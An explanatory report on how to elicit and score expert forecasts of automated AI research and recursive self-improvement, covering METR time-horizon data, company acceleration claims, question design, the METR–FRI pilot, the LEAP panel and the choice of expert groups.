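# Eliciting Expert Forecasts of Automated AI Research When Experts Sharply Disagree

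## What experts disagree about when they forecast automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI models, are all pursuing it, and AI already writes most of their code. Experts disagree widely about how much it will speed up AI progress. Some expect a small speedup, others expect progress to become several times faster, and still others expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, eventually without needing people.

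Governments and companies have to plan before anyone can know which view is right, so they ask experts for forecasts. Structured elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for turning experts' beliefs into numbers. But two experts who give very different numbers may be answering different questions, or may agree on every fact and still expect different outcomes.

### How assistance could become a loop

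Building an AI model involves a repeated cycle. Researchers decide which idea to test, engineers write the code, specialised chips run the experiment for hours or weeks, and someone works out what the result means. An AI assistant speeds up some of these steps while people direct and check the work. AI systems that replaced researchers would go through the whole cycle, including choosing what to test, without waiting for a person.

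Either arrangement can be part of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Such a loop does not necessarily accelerate. Suppose that AI capability, on some agreed measure, doubles in 12 months, and that each doubling makes research *a* times faster but makes the next doubling *b* times harder, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. Each doubling then takes *b/a* times as long as the one before. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1.5, successive doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and the pace keeps rising until it reaches some physical limit. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 2, they take 12, 16 and about 21 months, and progress slows down even if AI systems do all the research. Acceleration sustains itself only if *a* stays above *b*, and much of the argument among experts is, in effect, about the size of those two numbers.

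For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them described roughly the same progression. First, AI tools make researchers more productive but still need human oversight. Then AI systems handle parts of a project on their own while people set the direction. Finally, AI systems run complete research cycles independently. Predictions diverged about what happens after that.

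### Why researchers expect different outcomes

Researchers who expect strong acceleration often start from the time horizons estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One company researcher told the interviewers that this length had been doubling about every four months, and that a 40-hour horizon, a full working week, was perhaps five doublings away. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a follow-up essay from August, adds a reason to expect AI research to move faster than other fields. A computer can check whether code works, which makes programming far easier to train models on than work that depends on taste, and each better model is also a better tool for making the next one.

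Sceptics point to the parts of research that faster coding does not speed up. Limits on computing power came up in 11 of the 25 interviews. A company with a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments, however quickly its AI systems write the code for them. Five interviewees named data as a limit. Fifteen, including some optimists, distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data. An older argument about diminishing returns underlies these objections, and Field and colleagues trace it to the AI researcher François Chollet.

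*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own progress, replies that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI does well. Anthropic also tested research judgment directly by asking models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the human choice left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The results support the optimists about the trend and the sceptics about the models' current ability.

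Views also differed by employer. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. Field reports that, of the 21 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected existing scaling trends to be enough. Only two of the 25 interviewees dismissed recursive self-improvement outright, though 16 expressed doubts at some point about the "recursive" part, the idea that gains would compound.

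Interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. If company researchers are more confident because they watched their models beat expectations from the inside, their confidence is evidence for their forecasts. If people who were already confident chose to work at these companies, it is much weaker evidence. The companies also have money at stake. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending. The interviews cannot show which explanation is right. The team invited 182 people, found ten of its 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. The results are useful for identifying the arguments but unreliable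 for estimating how many researchers hold each one.

By August 2026 AI systems had reached some of the milestones that interviewees had proposed as warning signs, but the dispute continued. Field lists top human-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an "AI Scientist" from the company Sakana that produced peer-reviewed workshop papers, and a setup by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent repeatedly changes training code, tests the result, and keeps or discards the change.

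### The same events, read differently in late 2026

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's latest figures showed time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Sceptics can cite another result from the same report. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, an open-ended research job, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

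Anthropic had seen a very different result on a research problem with a numerical score. Its AI agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible outcomes, compared with about 23% for two human researchers working for a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for an employee.

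Experts disagree more about how far the time-horizon trend carries over to ordinary research than about the trend itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found a much larger gap. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

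Estimates of how much research has sped up differ just as much. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR staff then spent eleven weeks at the company. They estimated that its models' capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

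Google DeepMind gave two accounts of AI's role in its own progress within about six weeks. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

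### Four kinds of disagreement

Some of this conflict arises because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. As Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Kavukcuoglu meant AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug the next model, and did not claim that the loop runs on its own. This difference resolves only part of the contradiction between DeepMind's two accounts, since a major factor in faster releases ought to show up somewhere as a speed-up.

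"Speed-up" is just as ambiguous. In the poll, Anthropic's staff compared working with AI to working without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either a newer or an older model to make a training script run faster, and those with the newer model got to the same result 1.8 times as quickly. METR's figure of 1.9 is about the rate at which a benchmark score rises. All three numbers could be right at once. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and readers could easily have taken that for any of the three.

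Experts also work from **different facts**. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's risk report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that, after reading the private version, METR thought the company's July models might already have crossed METR's early warning threshold. The gap between insiders and outsiders may widen, because half of the 20 interviewees who addressed the question expected companies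 to keep their most research-capable models to themselves.

Experts who agree on the facts may still hold **different causal models**, meaning different views of what limits progress. They can therefore draw different conclusions from the eightfold rise in code. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of research work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p/s*) times faster. If coding was half of the work and became eight times faster, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.8, and even instant coding would only double its speed. An expert who thinks coding was 80% of the work gets a factor of 3.3 from the same observation, and one who thinks chips were always the bottleneck gets almost no speedup. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a bottleneck model to work out what Anthropic's figure implies for research speed, and noted that colleagues at METR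 disagree with the model's assumptions.

Finally, experts bring **different starting assumptions** about how likely rapid change was. In the case of METR's report, its staff and Anthropic's had both seen the hidden evidence, and both remained very uncertain about how to put it together. Outside readers reacted according to what they had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz himself had long assumed rapid acceleration and adjusted his view only slightly. The interviewees also reasoned from different periods of history. Academics recalled decades of unfulfilled promises about AI, while a company researcher recalled objections from recent years that "turned out to be false".

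An organiser can remove disagreements about meanings by writing a better question, and can narrow disagreements about facts by giving every expert the same evidence, if companies will release it. Disagreements about causal models and starting assumptions are harder to reduce. The section on each method covers which of these four kinds of disagreement the method can reduce.

### Basic terms and the four methods

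Elicitation usually produces either a probability or a set of quantiles. A quantile is a value that the expert thinks the true answer has a given chance of falling below. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Cotra's 20% quantile was about 15 hours, the 50% quantile 24 hours and the 80% quantile about 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. METR has since added harder tasks to its test, so the 27 hours it reported in November is not a clean test of either the forecast or Cotra's later criticism of it.

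Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose Ana and Ben each give an 80% chance to 20 events. Sixteen of Ana's events happen, so she is well calibrated at that level. Only 11 of Ben's happen, so he is overconfident, and on this record his "80%" means something closer to 55%.

Aggregation combines several people's forecasts into one. The choice of formula matters most when the experts disagree. For example, if three experts expect research to go 1.2, 1.5 and 6 times faster, the median is 1.5 and the mean is 2.9.

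Four methods organise this work differently. In Delphi, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert makes a private estimate, discusses the reasons with the group, and makes a second private estimate. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon know. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides work together to find the evidence that would change their minds.

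## Writing questions about automated AI research that can be scored

Nobody can score a forecast on the question "Will AI research automate itself?", because two people could watch the same events and give opposite answers. An organiser has to replace it with a question that specifies an observable quantity, a threshold, a deadline and a judge, and has to write down in advance how the judge should treat unclear cases. Forecasters call the instructions to the judge the resolution rules.

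An organiser using METR's time horizons might ask, "What is the probability that, before 1 January 2029, METR will publish a 50% time horizon of at least 170 hours for any AI model?" (170 hours is about a month of full-time work.) This question specifies the quantity, threshold, deadline and judge, but not how to score unclear cases. METR might change its tests, stop publishing, or report only that a model has gone beyond what the tests can measure. The organiser could decide that METR's newest method counts, that a reported minimum of 170 hours or more counts as a yes, and that three named reviewers will vote if METR has stopped publishing.

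A question based on METR's measure leaves room for dispute about the answer if it does not name the version, because METR has already had to change its tests. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and models were becoming too capable for them. The revised tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from about 165 days to 131. The new figure is within the old one's margin of error, but over three years the two rates lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of more than three.

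A question can also become outdated within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In late 2025, LEAP asked for the best score any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. Each problem therefore moves the score by almost seven percentage points.

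### Which quantity to forecast

Benchmark scores are the easiest quantity to check, since companies publish them with each new model, but they can rise without research getting any faster. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, uses automatic tests to decide whether a model's code passes. METR reports in its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and largely leave out the choice of research ideas, where sceptics expect AI to struggle. A newer benchmark, *TasteVal* (2026), compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. It expresses the result as a multiplier on the value of the computing power spent on experiments, which is much closer to what forecasters want to know.

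*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, raises another difficulty by arguing that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A rise from 40% to 50% might take a small improvement, and a rise from 50% to 60% a much larger one. If that is right, a benchmark can settle whether a model has reached a given score by a given date, but not whether progress has become three times as fast.

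Task length is measured in a more natural unit, hours of skilled human work, and it bears more directly on research, where projects last weeks or months. Its weakness, which divided experts in late 2026, is that much of research lacks the checkable answers that METR's tasks have.

Companies can easily count the share of their code that AI writes, but outsiders cannot check the count. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% of new code at Google. This share is only loosely connected to the pace of research, since Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up even with AI writing most of its code. The measure also becomes uninformative near 100%, just when automation might start to matter most. Shares of computing power have more room to change. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months,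 but outsiders cannot tell whether that share is large without knowing the starting level.

The quantity closest to the actual dispute is how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself without more staff or chips. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

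- the growth in algorithmic efficiency that a given growth in research effort produces, which they put at about 1
- the gain in research effort from one more ECI point
- the gain in ECI points from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each unit of growth on a logarithmic scale

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so one more ECI point would have to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported came while its models rose 16 ECI points, a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think 9% is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

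An organiser could turn this into a question about a randomised trial in which researchers use one of two models that are a point apart. Only an AI company could easily run such a trial on its real research. Unless the company committed to running it and publishing the result, the organiser would have no one to settle the question.

### Effective compute and the meaning of "three times faster"

Effective compute measures AI progress by combining growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better algorithms have halved the amount needed for any given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI converted algorithmic progress into extra computing power in this way. Later models of automated AI research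 adopted the idea. Effective compute suits the dispute because it covers overall progress and, unlike a benchmark score, has no maximum.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a rough estimate of tenfold growth a year in effective compute. Because this growth compounds, "three times faster" is easy to misread. It means fitting six years of growth into two. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by *g*⁶ in six years, and matching that in two years requires a yearly factor of *g*³. Tenfold growth a year would therefore become thousandfold growth. Someone who imagined thirtyfold growth would be forecasting an acceleration of only about 1.5 times.

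If the supply of chips stayed on trend, better algorithms would have to make up most of the difference. Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for algorithms. With chips still contributing a factor of four, algorithms would have to improve 250-fold a year for the total to reach a thousand. That is roughly six years of algorithmic progress at the present pace in a single year, since 2.5⁶ is about 244.

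However, nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all stages together. If the rate is tenfold, algorithmic progress would need to speed up only about fourfold. Since 2024, companies have published little about the computing power behind their models, so the estimates are unlikely to converge soon.

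A deeper problem with effective compute is that an algorithm's value can depend on how much computing power it runs on. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one that used 30 times more computing power. Effective compute is highly relevant but hard to measure, so a question about it needs unusually careful resolution rules.

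### The 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute

In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey, run with FRI, that used effective compute as its main quantity. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight experts experienced in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. They gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is the threefold acceleration worked out above.

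To compare an earlier model with a later one, participants imagined a team that had only the earlier model's algorithms and about three months to adapt them to more computing power. The growth in effective compute was the factor by which the team would need to increase its computing power to match the later model. METR and FRI specified that a hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether the models matched, using benchmarks and other investigations to compare their economic value. Researchers had often compared models by how well they predict text, but that measure misses gains from later stages of training, such as those that produce reasoning models.

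This definition is careful, but it relies on a hypothetical judge who would have to estimate something nobody can observe. METR also saw signs in the participants' written reasons that some had understood the concepts differently. The definition probably reduced disagreement about meanings without removing it.

The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought a big acceleration in the supply of computing power was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

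METR and FRI also asked conditional questions, in which forecasters assume that one event has happened and give the probability of another. Participants considered several results that AI systems might achieve by 2027:

- **Beating human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month.** The experts' median rose from 20% to 20.5% and the superforecasters' from 8% to 18%.
- **Beating human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day.** Neither group thought this would tell them much, since many participants already expected it to happen. One wrote that novelty and open-ended planning mattered more and that the benchmark did not capture them well.
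- **Convincing a panel of experts that AI can replace human researchers.** The experts thought this would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

Other publications have repeated the numbers with less detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the event as six years of "advancement" in two, without mentioning effective compute. It then reports that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" for the month-long projects, which is true of the superforecasters but omits that the experts' median hardly moved.

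### Whether one result would settle the disagreement

METR concluded that finding out whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects "resolves most of their disagreement" about acceleration. If AI succeeds, the gap between the medians does shrink, from 12 percentage points to 2.5. But the result could also go the other way, and a forecaster's answers imply a probability for that case too. For any one person,

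P(acceleration) = P(success) × P(acceleration if success) + P(failure) × P(acceleration if failure).

Suppose one expert and one superforecaster each gave their group's median answers. Suppose also that the expert gives AI a 60% chance of success on the month-long projects and the superforecaster gives it 30% (both numbers are invented). The expert's probability after a failure must then be (20 − 0.6 × 20.5)/0.4, or about 19%. The superforecaster's must be (8 − 0.3 × 18)/0.7, or about 4%.

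| | Expert | Superforecaster | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 20% | 8% | 12 |
| If AI succeeds | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 |
| If AI fails | about 19% | about 4% | about 15.5 |

A failure would leave the expert and the superforecaster further apart than they began, and the superforecaster thinks failure is more likely. The expert's forecast barely moves in either case, so the result is useful evidence only to the superforecaster. Even a success would only bring both forecasts to about a one in five chance of the acceleration, without settling whether it will happen. A crux is a question whose answer would change one or both sides' view on the main dispute. The section on adversarial collaboration explains how to measure a crux's value, taking both possible answers into account.

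Real medians may not follow this arithmetic, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people. Suppose three forecasters all give success a 50% chance. Their probabilities of acceleration are 10%, 20% and 60% after a success, and 2%, 20% and 2% after a failure, so their overall probabilities are 6%, 20% and 31%. The medians are 20% after a success, 2% after a failure and 20% overall, but applying the formula to the first two gives 11% overall. Readers therefore cannot infer from the pilot's medians what the groups would believe after a failure. An organiser has to ask each person how likely the condition is, and for one forecast if it is met and another if it is not. METR calls some of its aggregate figures fragile, because participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

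Conditional questions also have a practical drawback, since nobody can score the forecasts unless the condition comes true. The 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November 2026 is still well short of a month of open-ended research.

Participants in the pilot disagreed much more about what acceleration would do to the world. They gave probabilities for four extreme events, which included global energy consumption doubling or halving in a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap. If both groups had tripled their forecasts, for example, 18% would have become 54% and 0.5% would have become 1.5%.

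The written reasons suggest that the two groups had different causal models. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were split on whether it had arrived and doubted that it would have such effects, citing physical limits and human intervention. A better question about the same final events would not reconcile these models. The organiser could ask about the steps in between, such as the probability of artificial general intelligence given a threefold acceleration, and the probability of a jump in energy use given artificial general intelligence. The answers would at least show which step accounts for most of the gap.

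### Questions settled by a later vote

When no instrument measures the quantity, an organiser can appoint a panel to vote on what happened. LEAP took this approach in a 2025 question with three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Participants forecast the percentage of LEAP panellists who, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23%, which FRI reported as the average expert's probability of rapid progress.

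A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, noted that a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote might mean a 70% or a 90% chance of winning. Likewise, panellists who expected 30% to choose "slow" would have answered 30% whether they were barely confident or almost certain.

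titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that FRI's report had run together. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. The forecaster also thinks that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice 90% of the time if progress really was rapid, and 20% of the time if it was not. The probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

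When the question asks what share of panellists will choose "rapid", the best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. A forecaster might see a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expect 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. LEAP penalised the square of the error, so the forecaster's best answer is the average of those two shares weighted by their probabilities, about 35%. If LEAP had penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would have been 20%. The same belief in a 23% chance of rapid progress can therefore produce an answer of 20%, 23%, 35% or 36%.

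Few participants probably worked this out, since the question was three and a half pages long. The superforecaster David Mathers, who took part, later said that he had misread it. By early December 2025 FRI had corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The new wording matches the question, but there is still no way to tell from it how each participant understood the question, so titotal thinks the result will stay hard to interpret.

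FRI's researchers defended the method itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true and that a vote gives the organisers something to score. Ezra Karger of FRI added that asking about the panel helps separate a stubborn person's own opinion from what other experts will conclude. titotal replied that one number cannot separate the two. A forecaster who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress has an even chance may give the same answer as one who thinks the panel will vote at random. Karger also objected that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not undermine the report as a whole.

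Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress, and participants could not choose anything slower. A member of the report's team answered that "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened. The section on drawing numbers from each expert discusses whether such a scenario pulls people's answers upwards, along with other effects of wording.

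titotal's remedy was to ask separately for each forecaster's own probability, for the probability that the panel will most often choose each scenario, and for the share of the panel that would agree if the forecaster turned out to be right. The organisers can score the second answer, while the first records what the forecaster believes.

The same approach would fix the weakest part of the METR and FRI pilot, its imaginary judge. An organiser could name real panel members, decide what evidence they will see, and set a date for their vote. Forecasters would then estimate both the probability that a threefold acceleration will take place and the probability that a majority of the panel will find that it did. If the two answers differ widely, the organiser can ask the forecaster what mistake they expect the panel to make.

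## Choosing the panel: researchers, company insiders, superforecasters and AI forecasters

In the 2025 pilot by METR and FRI, experts thought a threefold acceleration was much more likely than superforecasters did, so a single forecast for the whole group would have depended on how many of each the organisers invited. The same problem arises on most questions about AI. FRI's white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to the uncertainty each expert expresses, so inviting different people can change the result substantially.

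### What each group brings

Academic researchers know from experience how methods fail, and most of them do not depend on one AI company's success. But people can be very good at training models without having thought much about where the field is going. AI Impacts, a research project, regularly surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its *FAQ* on methods reports that only 10.3% of 2023 respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of researchers may also include too many optimists about AI's potential.

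Company insiders see unreleased models, failed experiments and plans for new chips months before anyone else. Many also own shares in their employer, which could push their forecasts up or down, since a company may want investors to expect fast progress and regulators to expect slow, manageable progress. Confidentiality is a separate problem, because the other panellists can't check the reasoning behind a forecast if the insider can't reveal it.

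Superforecasters have proven skill, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two, and few of them have money or a career at stake in AI. They usually start from how often similar events have happened, which works well for elections and wars but offers little guidance on an event with no close precedent.

These groups also overlap socially. Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the closely linked rationalist and effective altruist communities take forecasts unusually seriously and are heavily involved in AI safety. An organiser who recruits through such a network may end up with a researcher, a company insider and a superforecaster who have all read the same essays and started from the same estimates.

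### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best long-run comparison of experts and superforecasters comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams formed by merging these. In the fourth stage, each team read a summary of another team's forecasts and reasons.

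FRI rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments, yet few people changed their minds. At the end, the experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. (FRI later ran a longer debate on AI risk, which the section on adversarial collaboration describes.)

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, well within what chance could produce. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters missed by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

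| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

All four events happened largely because language models improved faster than people had expected. If they count as one surprise, the odds in favour of the experts' view of AI are roughly 2 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1, but that assumes the events were independent.

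The climate questions make the experts' advantage look smaller still. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters on the cost of green hydrogen. In both fields, experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Part of their success on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own field.

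Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI points out that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat the extended trend either. An organiser should therefore publish a plain extrapolation next to the panel's forecast and ask panellists who depart from it to explain why.

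### LEAP's forecasts against events

FRI's LEAP survey, which began in 2025, has a much larger panel. Its 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Only 20 of the industry members worked at one of the leading AI companies. This mix suits LEAP's broad subject, which runs from electricity use to companionship. For a question about automated AI research, though, it means that economists and policy specialists make up 55% of the panel, while people who could have watched such research from the inside make up about 6%.

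LEAP's panellists have mostly underestimated progress on technical questions. Their forecast for the LiveCodeBench Pro programming test was out of date within weeks. In spring 2026 they forecast the longest task, as measured by METR, that any AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

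Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panellist, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including Todd's own. Todd had forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

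Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, also did well. Its lead authors' own assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

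This ranking deserves some caution because Todd compared formal forecasts with a scenario and with executives' public remarks, which can't all be scored in the same way. Progress was also unusually fast during the 18 months, which favors anyone who always predicts fast progress. A slowdown would be a much harder test for company leaders. Todd and most other forecasters have so far been right to expect little effect on economic output and employment.

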